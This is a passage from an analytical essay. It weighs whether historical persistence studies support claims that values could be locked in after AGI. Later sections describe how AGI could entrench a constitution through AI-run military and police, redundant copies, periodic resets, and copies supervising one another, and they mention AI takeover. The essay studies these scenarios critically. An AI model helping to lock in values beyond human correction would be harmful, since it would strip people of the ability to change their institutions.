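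Small samples also exaggerate effects. Nunn's 52 countries are too few to detect a modest effect on income reliably, so if the true effect is modest, the estimate will be significant only when chance has made it much too large. Sevilla assumed a true standardised effect of 0.13, the average for a set of other factors related to national income. Under that assumption, a study like Nunn's that reached significance would overstate the effect about threefold on average.

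### What the pooled estimates rest on

Sevilla reviewed this research partly to help decide how far MacAskill's book should rely on it. His pooled effects, 0.28 for correlations and 0.11 for natural experiments, are therefore among the few figures from this literature that someone thinking about the long-term future could use. The natural-experiment figure rests almost entirely on two studies, though its standard error of only 0.02 makes it look precise.

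The table gives each effect's size and standard error after Sevilla's correction for multiple testing. The last column shows each estimate's weight in the average when estimates are weighted by precision, which is roughly what Sevilla did.

| Natural experiment | Effect | Standard error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades and trust | 0.10 | 0.03 | 63% |
| Self-governing medieval cities in Italy | 0.11 | 0.04 | 36% |
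| Slave trades and income | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.5% |
| Medieval ports and religious riots in South Asia | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| Plough and women's work | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.1% |

Neither of the first two findings is secure. When Sevilla left out respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, the effect on trust fell to 0.03 and was no longer significant. He still believes the result, because those respondents are about a quarter of the sample and there is no obvious reason to exclude them. That seems reasonable, but the drop means the finding may describe one part of West Africa better than it describes the continent as a whole.

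The Italian estimate comes from data that Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales collected to test whether medieval self-government left cities with more civic spirit. They used the presence of a bishop as an instrument, because bishops helped townspeople organise. Sevilla could not confirm their results for the number of non-profit organisations or for cheating in school mathematics exams. The result that held up was that formerly independent cities were more likely to have won a gold medal for resisting the fascists in 1943–1945, which Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales had not tested in this way. Sevilla describes himself as "cautiously optimistic but not convinced".

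The averaging also pushes up the figure of 0.11. Sevilla averaged the sizes of the effects and ignored their signs, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. The average would be above zero even if none of the causes had any effect. He also hand-picked the results, so the figure is closer to the effect reported in a successful persistence study than to the lasting effect of a typical historical event.

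### The medieval Church

Of the seven studies, Sevilla considers the one by Schulz and colleagues the cleanest case of long-term persistence. They argue that the Western Church broke up extended families by forbidding practices such as cousin marriage, and that this made people more individualistic. Sevilla rates the correlation as strong and found no spatial autocorrelation in the errors. But Conley and Kelly's corrected p-value for the study is 0.28.

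Sevilla's main check relates individualism to the number of centuries a country spent under the Western Church, while Conley and Kelly relate it to the strength of kinship ties, the middle step in the argument. When Sevilla tried kinship ties, he too found signs of spatial autocorrelation. So Conley and Kelly's result casts doubt on the middle step but does not directly contradict his main result.

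Much of the large effect of 0.49 that Sevilla reports for whole countries could still reflect other differences between Western Europe and the rest of the world. Sevilla notes that Kelly found no significant relation in the country data after controlling for world region. When Sevilla compared regions within Europe, the effect was only 0.03. The estimate of 0.12 for immigrants' children is more convincing, but their parents came from only 36 areas. Schulz and colleagues also had no natural experiment, so even a solid correlation would not show that the Church was the cause.

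### Whether the effects fade

Sevilla's seven effects are too few and too varied to show whether historical effects fade. Measuring the same effect at several dates would be a better test. Two of the studies allow this in a rough form, and Sevilla found no steady decline in either.

In Germany, towns that had plague pogroms were not clearly more likely to take part in the Hep-Hep riots, a wave of attacks on Jews in 1819. A link to the pogroms is visible in the 1920s but not in the 1933 vote. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that an old hatred stayed hidden until a crisis brought it out. Sevilla isn't persuaded, and the idea is hard to test because the records would look the same whether the hatred was hidden or absent. In Italy, the effect of medieval independence appears in the wartime medals but not in measures of civic life from the 2000s. The effect might have faded in those sixty years,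 but Sevilla thinks it more likely that resisting fascism and joining a local association are different things.

Sevilla therefore leaves the question open. How fast the effects fade matters more for the long-term future than how large they are now. A standardised effect of 0.11 would fall below 0.001 in 700 years if it halved every century, but would still be 0.11 after a million years if it never faded.

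## The inference from historical persistence to AI-era lock-in

An argument from persistence studies to AI-era lock-in would run as follows:

1. Some past events fixed differences in values or institutions for centuries.
2. Whatever preserved those differences, or something stronger, will operate after AGI.
3. So values set during the transition to AGI could last at least as long.

Even if this argument succeeds, it only reaches centuries, while writers on lock-in have millions of years in mind.

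### Who uses persistence studies

According to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* (2022), an earlier draft of the book discussed Nunn's persistence studies of the slave trades, including the one on trust. After reading criticisms by Kelly and others, MacAskill commissioned Sevilla's review, and then "did not feel confident enough" in the findings to keep them. The bibliography of his later essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists no persistence studies.

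Yet MacAskill thinks lock-in is likely. In 2022 he put the chance that values ever become locked in above 80%, provided civilisation survives until then, and the chance of it happening this century above 10%, though he stressed that these figures were extremely uncertain. In 2025 he estimated that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He based that estimate on what AGI would make possible, and he uses history mainly to show that rulers try to entrench their values and sometimes succeed. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

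### Values that lasted and values that did not

The book's chapter on lock-in begins with Confucianism. From around the sixth or fifth century BC, Confucians competed with several rival schools in a period called the Hundred Schools of Thought. The Qin dynasty favoured one of the rivals, Legalism. The dynasty burned books and executed scholars, but fell about fifteen years after unifying China. Confucians gained power under the Han dynasty that followed. MacAskill compares Chinese culture during the Hundred Schools to molten glass, and says it had set by the Song dynasty, which began in 960. He sees this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" elsewhere, and thinks the whole world is now in a plastic period that AI could end.

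The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how plastic a society is. This gap is serious because any contest that one side eventually wins will look open beforehand and settled afterwards. The historical record can also mislead. The historian Liang Cai, whom MacAskill follows, found that Emperor Wu of the Han, traditionally credited with making Confucianism the state doctrine, employed only six Confucian officials in half a century. Twelve reached leading positions in 25 years under a later emperor, Xuan, and Confucians then backdated their success to Wu's reign.

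Schliesser also points out that the Hundred Schools flourished while China was divided into warring states, and he thinks the absence of an empire helped. If so, Chinese thought may have become more uniform because one state conquered the others, and this uniformity wouldn't show that societies become harder to change as they age.

The evidence that Confucian values still matter comes from the World Values Survey, in which countries such as China and South Korea form a distinct, highly secular group. MacAskill calls this suggestive but not conclusive. The grouping uses only a handful of the values in the survey, and a country's average answer can change dramatically from one round to the next. The evidence also concerns differences between countries, which can last even while values change in all of them.

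For institutions, the division of Korea is a clearer case, though it covers only one lifetime. MacAskill's notes list income per person in 2018 as $37,928 in the South and $1,596 in the North, a ratio of about 24 to 1, although the northern figure is unreliable. Before the division, northern Korea was not obviously poorer.

But a very old institution can still end. Slavery existed in early farming civilisations from Egypt to China, and governments abolished it across the world in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. MacAskill thinks abolition could easily not have happened. He guesses that if history were rerun a hundred times, at least 1% of people would still be enslaved at today's level of technology in 10 to 90 of the reruns. If he is right, slavery ended partly through luck, and its age was a poor guide to how long it would last.

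### Thorstad's case that lasting effects are rare

The philosopher David Thorstad cites persistence studies for the opposite purpose in *The scope of longtermism*. He doubts that the long-term effects of people's choices usually outweigh the short-term ones. Part of his case is persistence scepticism, the view that most actions have no large effect on the long-term future.

Thorstad argues that the probability of a long-term effect usually falls quickly as the size of the effect grows. Suppose the possible effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal in value to saving ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and larger effects are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected total. If instead an effect ten times larger were only five times less likely, each tenfold step would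 add twice as much to the expected total as the step before, and rare, enormous effects would account for most of it.

Persistence studies can't easily distinguish these two cases. If researchers examined 300 events and found no enormous lasting effect, the true rate could still be 1%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time.

Thorstad's most striking evidence comes from studies of American bombing, by Davis and Weinstein on Japan and by Miguel and Roland on Vietnam. About half a century later, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

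These results show that places can recover from enormous destruction, but they don't measure values. A town could regain its population and income while its people's attitudes to war or government changed for good. The comparisons also miss anything that changed across a whole country. Thorstad acknowledges that the atomic bombing ended a major war, and the political changes after Japan's defeat reached both bombed and unbombed towns. If people moved back to Hiroshima because its location still suited trade and industry, the recovery may even be a sign that the old pattern of settlement persisted.

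Thorstad also describes the findings of persistence studies as largely negative. This isn't a fair description of what journals have published, and one of the works he cites for it is by Voth, who defends the field. But publication bias may hide many failures of persistence, so the full record could be closer to Thorstad's description than the published record is.

He adds that the positive findings are few and that critics dispute many of them, which Conley and Kelly's results support. He also notes that most of the causes, such as the slave trades, had short-term effects of comparable importance. That matters for comparing long-term with short-term effects, but not for judging how long values last.

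A referee for Thorstad's paper suggested that the field's methods may miss some kinds of lasting effect, and Thorstad invites anyone who shares this worry to offer other evidence. He also accepts that his argument may not apply to some choices. His example is a US programme that has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Extinction would be permanent, so preventing it could have an enormous lasting effect.

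In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill responds to the view that only extinction has predictable effects on the far future. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AIs, so anyone who thinks it would be bad in the long term must judge that one lasting civilisation would be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgment about AIs but refuse to make it about, say, a future dominated by the United States or by China.

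### How AGI could preserve values

MacAskill also considers the objection that societies have always been changing. He replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but always settles. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with later stability. Whether society will settle depends on whether AGI would remove the causes of past change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four such causes and argue that AGI could help remove each of them.

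| Cause of change | Example | What could prevent it after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or outside influence | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government, or something similarly dominant |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems that don't age and have backup copies |
| New technology | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped spread Protestantism | A world that has already invented all major technologies, or a coalition too strong for any invention to overturn |
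| Rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or let them succeed | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and police |

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI power over the military and police. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that the working systems had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

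Accurate storage is the easiest part of locking in values, and computers can store information far more accurately than parents pass on their attitudes. Suppose a stored 0 or 1 has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies to about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one disaster can't damage them all.

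If AGI can preserve values in this way, the argument doesn't depend on the persistence studies being right. If it can't, the mechanisms that preserved values in the past may not preserve them well after AGI either, because AGI would probably change the work people do and how they communicate. Norms that last because they are useful would be especially vulnerable to these changes.

Removing one cause of change may also have little effect if the others remain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

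The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution. Schliesser considers such agreement utopian. MacAskill describes routes to lock-in that don't need it. A single country could gain a decisive lead in AI, or different groups could settle star systems that are much easier to defend than to attack. Persistence studies can't help estimate how likely these routes are.

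Schliesser also argues that technology need not make values more uniform, since writing let people express far more ideas. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would probably agree, because they think AGI could preserve a wide variety of values. Whether a single set of values prevails would then depend on who holds power.

MacAskill would like humanity to debate its values for a long period before doing anything irreversible, with rules to stop any one country from dominating. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) fears that a body strong enough to enforce such rules could itself lock in the world's values.

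### Whether AI values would stay fixed

Hanson also objects that immortality does not guarantee stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software also changes, and it deteriorates. He doubts that an AGI's values will be in a separate module that learning does not alter.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman share some of this concern. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are spread out in the same way, new experiences could change them. The meaning of the concepts that define a goal could also change. For example, an AI system that had to preserve democracy would need to decide who gets a vote once people can make digital copies of themselves.

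To prevent drift, they suggest resetting AI systems often and having unchanged copies supervise experienced ones. Several copies could also judge important decisions after hearing the evidence in different orders. A majority vote would deal with random drift, but it wouldn't help if the same argument moved every copy in the same direction. An institution that feared this could keep its systems away from the argument or, in the extreme, halt philosophy and technology. But if it stopped technology too early, it might never be able to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

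Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could probably eliminate almost all internal drift, but they say they can't identify and exclude every source of it. They are less sure about aligning AGI and preventing drift than about storing information and resisting attack. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

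These are judgments about what is feasible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not change later.

### From centuries to millions of years

Suppose that an institution has the same chance h of ending every year. Its chance of lasting t years is then:

(1 − h)^t

If an institution had a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 600 years, roughly the time between the plague pogroms and Nazi Germany, and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The 0.1% is invented, and persistence studies do not estimate such risks. But the example shows that an institution can be likely to last for centuries and still have almost no chance of lasting for ten thousand years.

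To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the institution would need a yearly risk of about 0.00007%, roughly 1,400 times lower. Even if AGI eliminated 99% of the risk, the institution would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long. A very small risk of drift could therefore determine whether it lasts.

History cannot show that any institution has a yearly risk of ending this low. To be 95% confident of it from survival alone, researchers would need about 4.3 million years of observations, added up across similar institutions, none of which ended. That equals about 860 institutions each surviving 5,000 years, roughly the length of written history.

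MacAskill gives a reason why the risk might fall over time. A government that is secure for 10 years could use them to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods add up to about 1.3 million years, and a government with a 96% chance of surviving each one would have about an even chance of surviving them all. But the periods double in length, so the yearly risk would have to halve each time to keep the chance at 96%. A pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity would be some evidence that risk falls with age, if it could be measured. The end of slavery after thousands of years suggests that risk doesn't always fall with age.

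Old values could also shape the far future if they survive by ordinary means until AGI arrives and AGI then preserves them. MacAskill suggests that the values of the founders of the United States could do this. Their Constitution helped liberal values survive, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very long-term future. Persistence studies cover periods about as long as these values would need to survive before AGI, so they are more useful for asking which values people will bring to the transition than for asking how long those values will last afterwards.
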